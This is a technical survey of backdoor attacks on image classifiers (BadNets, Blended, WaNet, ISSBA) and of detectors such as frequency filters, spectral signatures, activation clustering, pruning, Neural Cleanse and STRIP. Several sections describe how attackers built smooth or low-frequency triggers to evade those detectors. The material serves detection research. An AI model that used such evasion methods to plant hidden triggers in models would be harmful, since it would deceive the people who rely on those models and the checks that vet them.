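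All these measures also need the original image, but a defender has only the suspicious one. Whether the defender can recognise the trigger therefore can't be judged from a high or low PSNR.

### Turning an image into frequencies

A filter that has no original to compare with can look for patterns that ordinary photographs rarely contain. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, makes some of them easier to find. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. For one colour channel of an N × N image,

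D(j, k) = w(j) · w(k) · Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)j / N] · cos[π(y + ½)k / N]

where g(x, y) is the pixel value at position (x, y), and w is a scaling factor. D(j, k) measures how much of the wave with horizontal frequency j and vertical frequency k the image contains. D(0, 0) depends only on the average brightness, and large values of j and k correspond to fine detail.

A sharp-edged trigger stands out because a local change affects every frequency, as a row of four pixels shows. If all four have the value 100, only the zero-frequency term is nonzero. Raising the last pixel to 200 changes all four terms, adding about −92, 71 and −38 to the three higher-frequency ones before scaling.

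Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so the high frequencies are weak. On average, a photograph's spectrum falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. The DCT is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's spectrum to the image's. A trigger with a lot of fine detail therefore shows up in the high frequencies, where the photograph's own spectrum is weak.

Zeng, Park and colleagues found strong high-frequency traces in all the triggers they examined in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), including BadNets and Blended. For Blended, they suggest that mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This explanation seems incomplete, because blending is linear and can't add frequencies that both pictures lack. The hard outlines of the Hello Kitty cartoon are a more likely source.

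### A detector that never sees the classifier

Zeng and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate the spectra of clean images from those of images they had damaged. They damaged images by adding white or coloured rectangles, random noise or shadows, or by blending in another image from the dataset. The CIFAR-10 training set had 50,000 clean and 50,000 damaged images. They then tested the detector on real attack triggers, all absent from the training data. For comparison, they also trained detectors on the raw pixels.

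| Trigger | Dataset | Found from frequencies | Found from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 92.55% | 17.42% |
| BadNets | PubFig | 96.94% | 72.27% |
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Blended | GTSRB | 99.43% | 69.91% |
| Blended | PubFig | 100% | 91.80% |

Over all the triggers and datasets, the frequency detectors found 98.5% of triggered images on average. Half the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the overall accuracy. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10, 12% on GTSRB and 1.5% on PubFig, which contains larger photographs of famous faces. The pixel detector's better figures on PubFig are weak evidence that it works there, because it also flagged about two-thirds of the clean faces.

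Blended was easier to find than the patch on every dataset, as it was for people.

The DCT is reversible, so an image's pixels and its frequencies contain the same information. Detectors did poorly on pixels because the evidence of a trigger is harder to learn from them. The detector's architecture also matters. On CIFAR-10, a linear detector found only 28.41% of BadNets images from their frequencies, while the six-layer network found 90.50%. The failure of one simple filter is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is undetectable.

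The detector needs no information about the attacked model or the exact trigger, but Zeng and colleagues chose kinds of damage that use the same general methods as known attacks. Training on random white rectangles prepares the detector well for BadNets, and training on random blends does the same for Blended, but none of the damage involved a warp.

The detector worked less well when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on GTSRB. It caught at least 96% of triggered signs for every attack, but it also flagged about 63% of clean signs. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 clean signs and 100 damaged ones. For BadNets, false alarms fell to about 17% and the detector still caught 95.95% of triggered signs, but detection of Blended fell to 45.67%. They blame the difference between the datasets. A detector trained on GTSRB and fine-tuned in the same way caught 98.92% of Blended images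 in a set of Chinese traffic signs.

### ISSBA and WaNet under frequency analysis

Zeng and colleagues did not test ISSBA or WaNet. In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) ran their detector on ISSBA, using images 128 pixels wide. It correctly classified 94.76% of GTSRB images and 85.34% of CelebA faces, compared with 96.03% and 99.74% for BadNets. ISSBA's noise is therefore somewhat harder to detect than a patch, at least on faces, but a detector that doesn't use the classifier still finds most of it.

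This is less surprising given how much of the image ISSBA changes. On GTSRB it left only 9.25% of pixel values unchanged and shifted 38.89% by five or more on the 0–255 scale. If its encoder leaves a fingerprint, a frequency filter may well detect it, because the encoder enlarges a small grid into a full picture, a step known to leave high-frequency artefacts in image generators.

Zhong and colleagues designed their own trigger to evade the detector. It changes only 0.73% of pixel values on GTSRB and 2.13% on CelebA, each by at most 1. The detector's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. When they removed the penalty on the number of changes, the trigger altered nearly half the pixels, still by at most 1. The detector's accuracy then rose above 90%, so many tiny changes were enough for a network to detect, as with a faint blend.

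WaNet's warp slightly blurs fine detail instead of adding any, so a frequency filter trained to look for extra high-frequency content could miss it. A filter trained on warped or blurred examples might recognise the loss of detail, although it would also have to cope with photographs that were already blurry. Tajalli and colleagues measured the size of the change WaNet makes, not how often a filter detects it, and their measurements do not cover ISSBA. The evidence that a filter can find WaNet is therefore mostly indirect. People caught 61% of the warped signs, and a trained filter might do better.

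Recent results for other triggers are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports results for a linear frequency detector trained and tested on the same kind of trigger. The detector's accuracy, averaged over clean and triggered images, was 86.9% for a coarse pattern, 71.0% for a finer one, and 58.7% for a sample-specific version of FTrojan, an attack that works in the frequency domain. The paper cautions that the detector's limited success on other triggers doesn't establish that they resist every frequency detector. Zeng and colleagues found a linear detector to be the weakest kind in their CIFAR-10 tests.

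### Smooth triggers

An attacker who knows about frequency filters can design triggers that avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues first tried blurring existing trigger patches and pictures, but attack success on CIFAR-10 averaged only 75.54% and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%.

They then searched for a smooth trigger using an ordinary classifier without a backdoor. At each step they worked out which small change would push an image towards the target label, removed the change's high frequencies, and added the rest to the trigger. With 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the trigger reached 97.25% attack success, and the poisoned model's clean accuracy was 84.54%, close to the unpoisoned model's 85.50%.

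On GTSRB, the original frequency detector found only 55.31% of images with a smooth trigger. Further training on images with that trigger raised the figure to 85.53%, but this doesn't show how well the detector would do against a new trigger. On CIFAR-10, training on the smooth trigger helped the detector with unseen blurred triggers, and it then found 89.37% of them. Training on one of the blurred triggers instead didn't help it find the others.

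Later attackers have tried to make triggers hard to detect in both pixels and frequencies. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) penalises visible changes in both. In *3S-Attack* (2025), Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues also try to make triggered images resemble clean ones in the network's internal features. Input filters can find many standard benchmark triggers, but they're not a general defence against backdoors.

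### Controls for a benchmark

A benchmark can run an input-only detector and the internal detector on the same images. The method of Zeng and colleagues suits this well because it needs only clean images, which the trusted set already provides. If the input-only detector gets an AUROC of 0.96 and the internal one gets 0.97, the internal score is poor evidence that the detector found an abnormal process. Because beating a weak filter proves little, the input-only detector should be strong, and its damaged training examples should include warped images.

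Both detectors can score highly without using the same evidence. To test this, researchers can train a second network on the same data without the poison and run the internal detector on it with the same triggered images. This network has no backdoor, so if the detector still separates clean from triggered images, it must be responding to how the images look. If the detector's AUROC is 0.97 on the backdoored network, a score of 0.95 on the clean network would suggest that the backdoor contributed very little, while a score near 0.5 would suggest that it contributed nearly everything.

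Tajalli and colleagues use a version of this comparison for individual channels, the separate feature maps in a convolutional layer. They measure how much each channel changes on average when they add the trigger, then divide the change in the backdoored network by the change in a clean one. If a channel changes by 6 in the backdoored network and 2 in the clean one, the ratio is 3. A trigger that disturbs both networks by similar amounts would have a ratio close to 1, even if the disturbance were large.

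The clean network is especially important for smooth triggers like the one Zeng and colleagues made. They searched for a pattern that pushes a clean classifier towards the target label, so their trigger probably causes large internal changes even in a network with no backdoor.

WaNet allows another test, because its noise-mode images contain a jittered warp that does not activate the backdoor. A detector that flags these images as often as triggered ones is probably detecting warping in general. A detector that flags them less often may still not have recognised the trigger, since the jitter also changes fine detail, which the detector could use to tell the two kinds of image apart.

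## Does a trigger spread over the whole image leave a weaker trace in the network?

A popular explanation for why WaNet and ISSBA escape some detectors is that full-image triggers leave a weaker trace in the network's activations. The network needs only a few dedicated neurons to recognise a white square, and these push the final representation of every triggered image strongly in one direction. A faint, spread-out trigger would instead act through many neurons that the network also uses for ordinary photographs, so normal variation would hide its effect.

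Li and colleagues argue that a network can encode a simple, fixed trigger with a few independent neurons, but may not be able to encode a sample-specific trigger this way. Nguyen and Tran suggest that older attacks are easy to find because a few backdoor neurons dominate, which they say doesn't happen in WaNet.

The explanation combines a claim about how many neurons respond with a claim about how far the representation moves, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a trigger raises the activations of 64 neurons by 1 each. No single neuron changes much, but the representation moves a Euclidean distance of √64 = 8. A trigger that raises one dedicated neuron by 3 moves the representation by only 3. A test for unusual neurons and a test for large shifts could therefore give different results for the same backdoor.

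### The traces that four methods look for

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can detect poisoned examples without assuming something about the data or the attack, such as separability. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, fine-pruning and Grad-CAM each make a different assumption, so a failure means something different for each.

**Activation clustering** starts from an idea close to mechanistic anomaly detection. A network may give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a Post-it on it, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the activations of the last hidden layer. They compressed these activations to a few dimensions, then split the images under each label into two clusters using k-means,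 an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups.

K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Besides comparing their sizes, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use the silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance a to its own group with the average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

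A point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, while a point equally far from both groups scores 0. They suggest treating a class as suspicious if its average score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Another option is to retrain the network without one group and see how the new network labels that group. If it labels most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned.

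In experiments, the clustering put more than 99% of poisoned examples in a different group from the genuine ones. The image triggers were a small pattern in the corner of a digit and a Post-it on a traffic sign, so the results don't show how well clustering would separate examples whose trigger covers the whole image.

**Spectral signatures** are a related idea from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Instead of looking for two groups, the defender finds the direction along which the representations in a class vary most. If R(x) is an image's representation, R̄ is the class average and v is that direction, the outlier score is

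τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum expected number of poisoned images, and retrains. This works if the trigger moves the representation far enough to become the main source of variation in the class.

Tran and colleagues tested triggers made of single pixels and small X and L shapes on CIFAR-10. They report the largest singular values, which measure the amount of variation along the main directions, before and after adding images with a single-pixel trigger:

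| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and triggered planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and triggered cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

With the triggered images included, the second value is close to the previous largest, and the third is close to the previous second. The trigger seems to have created a new main direction and moved the natural ones down a place. Tran and colleagues could not detect the triggers by running the same calculation on the pixels, so the network must have amplified the signal.

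In **fine-pruning**, the defender runs clean images through the network, removes the individual neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. This assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images rarely activate, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks. The original paper, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), reports that the method completely removed most backdoors with a fixed target label. For a traffic-sign attack that aimed only to cause any misclassification, the success rate fell from 99% to 29%.

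**Grad-CAM** draws a heatmap of the parts of an image that contribute most to a chosen label. It takes the feature maps A_k from a late convolutional layer and adds them up with weights w_k:

H = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k)

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much, on average, a small increase in that map would raise the label's score. A patch trigger should produce a compact hot spot over the patch in the resulting heat map. SentiNet, a detector built on Grad-CAM, checks whether similar regions determine the label in different images.

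### How ISSBA and WaNet did

Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 models. After they removed 20% of the neurons, ISSBA still had an attack success rate above 95% on both ImageNet and face images. By then, the success rate of BadNets had collapsed, and that of their "Blended" attack, which used a faint square in the corner, had fallen below 10%.

So a trigger can be faint and still depend on neurons that pruning removes. Unlike both squares, ISSBA spreads over the whole image and its noise varies between images, and either difference could explain why it survived pruning. The result also depends on the network. Li and colleagues report that in VGG-16 on ImageNet, pruning 60% of the neurons cut the faint square's attack success rate to below 10%, while ISSBA's was still above 95%.

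Nguyen and Tran pruned WaNet networks on all four of their datasets. Clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, so pruning couldn't remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier.

Both results are good evidence that the backdoors don't rely on neurons that barely activate on clean images, but weaker evidence that they use many neurons. This kind of pruning would not remove a single neuron that responds to both airplanes and the trigger, because clean airplane images keep it active. Noise mode could also have changed which neurons WaNet uses, so the training recipe may explain some of its resistance to pruning.

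In Li and colleagues' experiments, the heatmaps highlighted the trigger regions of both corner squares, but not those of ISSBA. In a supplementary test, they also highlighted a block trigger even though its position changed from image to image. Nguyen and Tran's heatmaps for WaNet looked like those of a clean network.

This nearly follows from the definition of a full-image trigger. A heatmap shows where the evidence for a label is, and a trigger that covers the whole image has no particular location, though its effect could still be very strong. WaNet also changes pixels most along the outlines of objects, so a heatmap centred on the frog would be unsurprising even if the network had responded only to the warp.

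The spectral test is more relevant to how strong the trace is. Nguyen and Tran projected the representations of 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 images onto the direction of greatest variation, and the two histograms overlapped completely. They suggest that patch triggers have a spectral signature because a few neurons dominate. But the spectral method doesn't need such neurons, because it can detect a large enough combined shift in any direction, including one shared by 64 neurons.

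### When a high score means a clean image

Li and colleagues tested spectral signatures against ISSBA on 50 clean and 50 triggered images. They found unexpectedly large outlier scores for the clean images and count this as a failure of the defence. It does fail if the defender deletes the images with the highest scores, but if clean images consistently score higher than triggered ones, reversing the ranking would give a useful detector.

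The high proportion of poisoned images could plausibly explain such a reversal. At 10% poisoning, the ImageNet target class has 10,000 triggered images and only 500 genuine ones. Suppose the trigger moves the average representation by 8. The class average then lies about 0.4 from the centre of the triggered images and 7.6 from the centre of the genuine ones, so the genuine images are the outliers along that direction. Tran and colleagues assume that poison makes up less than half of the class, but here it makes up about 95%.

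This explanation applies only if Li and colleagues calculated the average and the main direction from the poisoned class. If they used only the 100 test images, half of each kind, the two centres would be equally far from the average, so something else must have raised the clean scores. Either way, the result is poor evidence that ISSBA's representations can't be separated.

### A separable trigger that the spectral method misses

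Even without this imbalance, the spectral method can miss a trigger that another detector would catch easily. Suppose 19% of the images labelled "airplane" carry a trigger, the same share as in Nguyen and Tran's test. The representations of genuine airplanes have a variance of 4 in one direction, which might run from planes in clear sky to planes on a runway, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. The triggered images vary in the same way, but the trigger also shifts their representations by a distance δ in a direction unrelated to sky and runway.

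Mixing the two groups raises the variance along the trigger's direction to

1 + p(1 − p)δ²

where p is the share of triggered images. With p = 0.19, p(1 − p) is 0.154. A shift of 3 therefore gives 1 + 0.154 × 9, or about 2.4. This is less than 4, so the spectral method chooses the sky–runway direction. Clean and triggered images have the same distribution along it, and the expected AUROC is 0.5.

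A detector given the trigger's direction would do much better. If the variation is normally distributed, the difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one has a mean of δ and a variance of 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.98 when δ is 3.

| Shift | Variance along the trigger's direction | Direction the spectral method chooses | AUROC if the trigger's direction is known |
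|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | Natural | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3.5 | Natural | 0.998 |
| 5 | 4.8 | Trigger | Above 0.999 |
| 8 | 10.8 | Trigger | Above 0.999 |

The switch comes at a shift of about 4.4. Just below it, the spectral method is guessing, although the two groups barely overlap.

The switch also depends on the number of triggered images. If they made up 1% of the class instead of 19%, the shift would have to exceed 17.4 before the trigger's direction came first. So few triggered images would contribute little variance, even though their representations would be just as far from the clean ones. A failed spectral test at a low poisoning rate is therefore even weaker evidence about separability.

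Tran and colleagues prove a related condition. If no direction has a variance above σ² within either group, and the poison makes up a share ε of the mixture, their method is guaranteed to separate the groups when

δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

In this example the right-hand side is 6 × 4 / 0.19, or about 126, so the guarantee applies only from a shift of 11.2. The guarantee is conservative, and the method already works at a shift of 8. More natural variation or a smaller share of poison raises the shift the guarantee requires, which shows why both make detection harder.

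A defender with a trusted set could avoid the mistake in this example by dividing the variation in each direction by the variation among clean airplanes. The natural direction would fall to about 1, and the trigger's direction would be the largest at 2.4. Activation clustering might also do better than the spectral method here. Plain k-means tends to divide a class across its widest spread, which is again sky and runway, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues first apply independent component analysis, which favours directions whose distribution isn't bell-shaped, such as a mixture of two shifted groups. Other detectors use several layers or correlations between features, so they may have evidence that no single direction in one layer provides.

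The overlapping histograms are fairly convincing evidence that the trigger does not dominate the variation in the layer Nguyen and Tran examined. None of this shows that WaNet's representations separate, though, because the histograms are compatible with both a shift of 3 and no shift at all.

### Small triggers can leave weak traces too

If spreading a trigger weakens its trace, a single-pixel trigger should be the easiest to detect, but the evidence on CIFAR-10 conflicts. Tran and colleagues found large spectral signatures with such triggers, while *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack as an example of a subtle trigger whose representations don't separate well. The survey is discussing a different clustering method, and the networks and numbers of poisoned images may also differ, but confining a trigger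 to 1 of 1,024 pixels evidently doesn't guarantee a clear trace.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean images separate in the network's latent space under a diverse set of existing attacks. It also produced both patch and blended backdoors whose poisoned images separate poorly from clean ones, so a trigger doesn't have to cover the whole image to leave a weak trace.

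### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Defenders using clustering or spectral analysis have to guess where the trigger's effect lies. Karayalçin and colleagues instead assumed full knowledge of the trigger, so their experiments can't serve as a defence, but they reveal a lot about what the network learned. They used BackdoorBench's vision transformers, which keep a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each tile of the image. An additional class token gathers information from the tiles, and the network bases its label on that token.

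To find the backdoor direction at a layer, they run each image through the network with and without the trigger, subtract the clean activations from the triggered ones, and average the differences:

r = average of (triggered activations − clean activations)

An average difference always exists, so it might be a harmless side effect of the trigger. They therefore tested whether it controls the label. They added the direction to the activations of clean images, and in a separate test they altered the network's weights so that no layer could write anything along it. The altered weights are W − r·rᵀ·W, with r scaled to length 1. Averaged over 33 networks in which the attack initially worked at least 90% of the time, the results were:

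| Test | Images given the target label |
|---|---|
| Triggered images, network unchanged | 97.7% |
| Clean images, direction added to the class token | 67.6% |
| Clean images, direction added to all tokens | 93.7% |
| Triggered images, direction removed from the weights | 6.7% |

Removing the direction hardly affected clean accuracy, which fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The network then assigned 64.7% of triggered images to their true class, up from 2.1%. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the trigger distorts the picture.

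WaNet and ISSBA followed the same pattern as the patches, so a single direction can largely control the backdoor even when the trigger covers the full image. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a trigger's effect consists of many small, unrelated changes. However, the experiments don't measure how well the direction separates individual clean and triggered images, and a direction can control the label without separating them with an AUROC of 0.98.

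Removal worked in every case except Blended on CIFAR-100, where removing the direction at 5% poisoning cut attack success only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Karayalçin and colleagues' analysis of the layers suggests that a single direction may not capture the whole trigger, because the early layers need a different feature for each tile. One tile may contain part of Hello Kitty's ear and another part of her bow. However, removal also worked for Blended on CIFAR-10, so cartoon triggers don't always resist it.

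### Static and stealthy triggers take different routes

Karayalçin and colleagues then repeated the steering at each layer. For BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, which use a fixed pattern, adding the direction to all tokens worked even in the earliest layers. The class token acquired the trigger information at a later layer in these attacks than in WaNet, ISSBA and BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image).

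They attribute this to what each tile contains. A slight warp or a little noise is present in every tile, so the network can detect it in each one separately and pass the result on immediately. To detect a patch or a cartoon, the network has to recognise particular content at a particular position. The order was similar in two other transformer designs, where WaNet's direction worked on the summary representation from about the middle layers onward, while BadNets' direction worked only in the last few layers.

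Blended behaves like the patches here, although it covers the whole image. The important difference therefore seems to be whether the network can use much the same clue in every tile, which covering more of the image doesn't guarantee. Information from the stealthier triggers reaches the class token sooner than information from the patch, which gives a detector more layers in which to find it, so these triggers are not simply weaker versions of the patch.

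Another experiment supports this. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for tiny changes to clean images, at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, that would make the network misclassify them. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction (1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated ones). On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the average similarity at layer 7 for images that ended up in the target class was 0.72 for WaNet and 0.08 for BadNets. Few images ended up in that class (128 of 3,200 for WaNet), but for those WaNet images, a barely visible change had much the same internal effect as the warp.

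### Finding WaNet in the weights

The early route to the class token suggested a way to find some backdoors without any images. The final layer has a row of weights c_i for each class i, and anything an earlier layer writes along c_i tends to raise that class's score. Early layers mostly process simple features, so they are unlikely to write directly towards "airplane" in a clean network. In a backdoored network they could, because the trigger is a simple feature that determines the label.

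Karayalçin and colleagues multiply c_i by the output weights W of the first few layers and score each class by the entries of c_iᵀW that exceed a threshold. They then compare the two highest-scoring classes:

Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of the other scores

The denominator has a minimum value, in case the other scores are all the same. A Z value above 3 counts as an outlier. If the target class scores 50, the next class scores 8 and the standard deviation is 3, Z is (50 − 8) / 3 = 14.

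The method easily detected WaNet and BPP with many combinations of threshold and number of layers. ISSBA was often borderline, and the method failed completely on TrojanNN, whose trigger is a patch. By this measure the patch leaves the weaker trace, which is the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, the WaNet and BPP transformers classified only about 72% of clean images correctly, while the BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and TrojanNN transformers classified between 81% and 84% correctly. The way the WaNet and BPP networks were trained evidently changed more than their response to a trigger, and it may have produced part of the pattern in the weights. ISSBA is probably the fairer example of what a faint full-image trigger does on its own, because its attacker changes only the data, but the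 method gives no clear answer for ISSBA.

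## How do detection rates compare with those for patch triggers?

Full-image triggers leave only some of the traces that detectors look for, so one detector can miss a WaNet model that another easily detects.

Detectors work in three main ways. Some reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. Some disturb the image or the network and check whether the predicted label changes. Others compare the network's activations with those for clean images.

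### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that WaNet passed with the help of noise mode, describes a trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, which gives each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The search for a small mask has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate class, such as "airplane".
2. Adjust m and p until most clean images from the other classes get that label, with a penalty that keeps the mask small.
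3. Add up the opacities to get the size of the mask.
4. Do the same for every class, and flag the model if one mask is unusually small.

The last step needs a definition of "unusually". Suppose the ten masks have sizes 12, 58, 60, 63, 65, 67, 70, 72, 75 and 80. The median is 66, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that distance by 1.48, to make it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 8.9. The smallest mask is 54 below the median, so its anomaly score is 54/8.9, or 6.1, which is above the traditional threshold of 2.

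The mask and pattern use the blending formula with a separate opacity for each pixel, so they can describe both a patch and Blended exactly. The mask's size is the sum of its opacities. A 3×3 patch has an opacity of 1 at nine pixels, for a size of 9, while Blended has an opacity of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, for a size of 204.8. Because Blended's mask is so large, the search could find the true trigger and still judge the model clean. It may still flag the model if a smaller pattern happens to activate the backdoor. No single mask and pattern can describe WaNet or ISSBA, because their pixel changes depend on the photograph.

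Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of ten CIFAR-10 models per attack. They counted a detection as a success only if it identified the right target class. Neural Cleanse succeeded in 90% of runs for BadNets, 82% for "blend" and 26% for WaNet, and it wrongly flagged clean models in 28% of runs. On GTSRB, however, the success rate was 72% for both BadNets and WaNet. They take "blend" from the Neural Cleanse paper rather than from Chen and colleagues, so it may not cover the whole image.

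They also tested MM-BD, which searches for an input that makes one class beat all the others by the widest margin, rather than reconstructing a trigger, on the theory that networks overfit to triggers. MM-BD identified WaNet in 90% of runs on CIFAR-10 and BadNets in 82%. But Yang, Miller and Kesidis used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack worked well, which was 0.1% for BadNets and 5% for WaNet. WaNet may have been easier to detect simply because its poisoning rate was 50 times as high.

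Their own improvement uses ten clean images per class to learn which features are typical of each class, such as airplanes, then penalises the search for using those features. Anything the search still finds that produces the label is more likely to be the backdoor. This raised Neural Cleanse's success on WaNet from 26% to 54%.

The same experiments give some of the best evidence that the training recipe matters, because Yang, Miller and Kesidis also changed the labels while keeping the trigger. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker wants to change the label of only one class, such as frogs. MM-BD's success rate on WaNet fell from 90% to 0% when the attack was one-to-one. They then stamped the BadNets patch on some images from the other classes and kept those images' correct labels, a little like WaNet's noise mode. This reduced the share of one-to-one BadNets models that Neural Cleanse identified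 from 94% to 48%, even though the small, visible patch was unchanged.

### Searching for the trigger inside the network

Newer methods drop the assumption that every triggered image contains the same pixel pattern. UNICORN trains extra networks to translate images into a form in which the trigger might look like a patch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead look for a change that is common to all images at one of the model's own layers. Their method, CEPA, gives each clean image x its own small change δ_x and minimises the average of

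−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ·‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²

Here p_t is the probability of the candidate class t, f gives the activations at the chosen layer, and μ is the common shift. The left-hand term pushes the images towards class t. The other term makes their activations all shift in the same way, however much their pixel changes differ. For a real target class, μ should be unusually long and the individual shifts should be unusually close to it.

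This assumption suits WaNet, whose pixel changes vary but could still produce one internal signal. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the anomaly scores for the length of μ at layer 5 were 27.5 for BadNets, 7.3 for a Hello Kitty blend, 7.1 for WaNet and 0.5 for a clean model. For agreement among the shifts, WaNet scored 4.1 and BadNets 2.5. The patch therefore caused a larger but less consistent shift than the warp, relative to the other classes in each model.

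These scores come from one network per attack, and WaNet needed nine times as many poisoned images to work about as well. The scores also depend on the layer. At layer 13, the clean model scored 2.02 for agreement, while the model with the blended trigger scored only 1.71. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest checking several layers and flagging a model if any score reaches 2, but that rule would flag their clean model.

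Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, identify another problem with searching over pixels. Such a search often ends in adversarial noise, a pattern that fools clean networks as well and so proves nothing. They restrict the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps:

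1. Start from random noise, and pick a source class and a target class.
2. At each of 50 steps, nudge the picture in the direction that makes the suspect classifier favour the target over the source.
3. Add a little fresh noise to what the classifier receives, so that fragile patterns don't survive.
4. Add the finished picture to real images of the source class, and measure how far their labels move to the target.

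DISTIL decides whether to flag a model from the highest score over all pairs of classes. It adds the same fixed pattern to every image, so it can't reproduce a warp. It can detect a WaNet backdoor only if the network also responds to some fixed pattern.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on BackdoorBench models with several architectures, along with 100 clean models. These are the accuracies at telling backdoored CIFAR-10 models from clean ones:

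| Method | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 76.4% | 65.2% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| UNICORN | 82.9% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 84.0% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 86.8% |
| DISTIL | 94.9% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 84.4% |

DISTIL does better on WaNet than Neural Cleanse on the patch, though its accuracy is 10.5 percentage points lower on WaNet than on BadNets. BTI-DBF, which separates normal image features from backdoor features before searching for a trigger, does slightly better on WaNet than on BadNets. That result calls for caution because Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that BTI-DBF flagged every clean model they gave it as backdoored.

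### Disturbing the image

At run time, STRIP mixes the suspicious image with randomly chosen clean ones and checks whether the model's label stays the same. A frog mixed with a ship, a cat and a truck should get a variety of labels. If the model labels every mixture "airplane", something in the frog image is overriding the other content.

STRIP measures the variety by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_i·ln p_i. If the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.97 and divides the rest equally among the nine other classes, the entropy is 0.20, compared with 2.30 if all ten classes are equally likely. STRIP flags images whose mixtures produce low-entropy predictions.

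A white square survives mixing fairly well, since it stays in the same corner at reduced contrast. If a Blended image has an opacity of 0.2, an equal mixture with a clean image z gives

½(0.2k + 0.8x) + ½z = 0.1k + 0.4x + 0.5z

Mixing leaves the pattern k at half its opacity, which may or may not be enough to activate the backdoor. It damages WaNet's trigger more, because it halves the warp's changes to the frog's outlines and lays an unwarped ship over them. The ship's sharp edges also fill in the regions that the warp had softened. ISSBA's encoder computed its noise for the frog alone, so the mixture may no longer contain the signal that activates the backdoor.

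*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) measured how often STRIP catches each trigger. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 68.7% of BadNets images, 65.2% of Blended, 56.2% of ISSBA and 7.9% of WaNet. In the WaNet test, it flagged 12.3% of clean images, a higher rate than for the warped ones. On GTSRB, it caught 80.4% of Blended images but only 32.0% of BadNets and 34.2% of WaNet, so the warp was no harder to detect than the patch.

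*NCCR* (2025) reports a STRIP score of 0.988 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.742 for Blended. It takes its attacks from the BackdoorBox toolbox. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which follows the toolbox's default CIFAR settings, describes a "Blended" trigger that is the same 3×3 patch as BadNets at an opacity of 0.2. If *NCCR* also used those defaults, both triggers covered the same nine pixels, and the score fell because the Blended trigger was fainter, not because it was spread out.

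Other detectors disturb the image in different ways. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. Multiplication amplifies a warp's pixel changes along with the rest of the image, so in principle it should preserve WaNet's trigger better than mixing does, until bright pixels reach the maximum of 255 and detail is lost. TeCo applies several corruptions, such as blur and noise, and compares how severe each must be to change the label. It relies on the trigger resisting some corruptions much better than others, so it can still detect a fragile trigger. For example, a warp of a fraction of a pixel probably survives a change of brightness better than it survives a blur.

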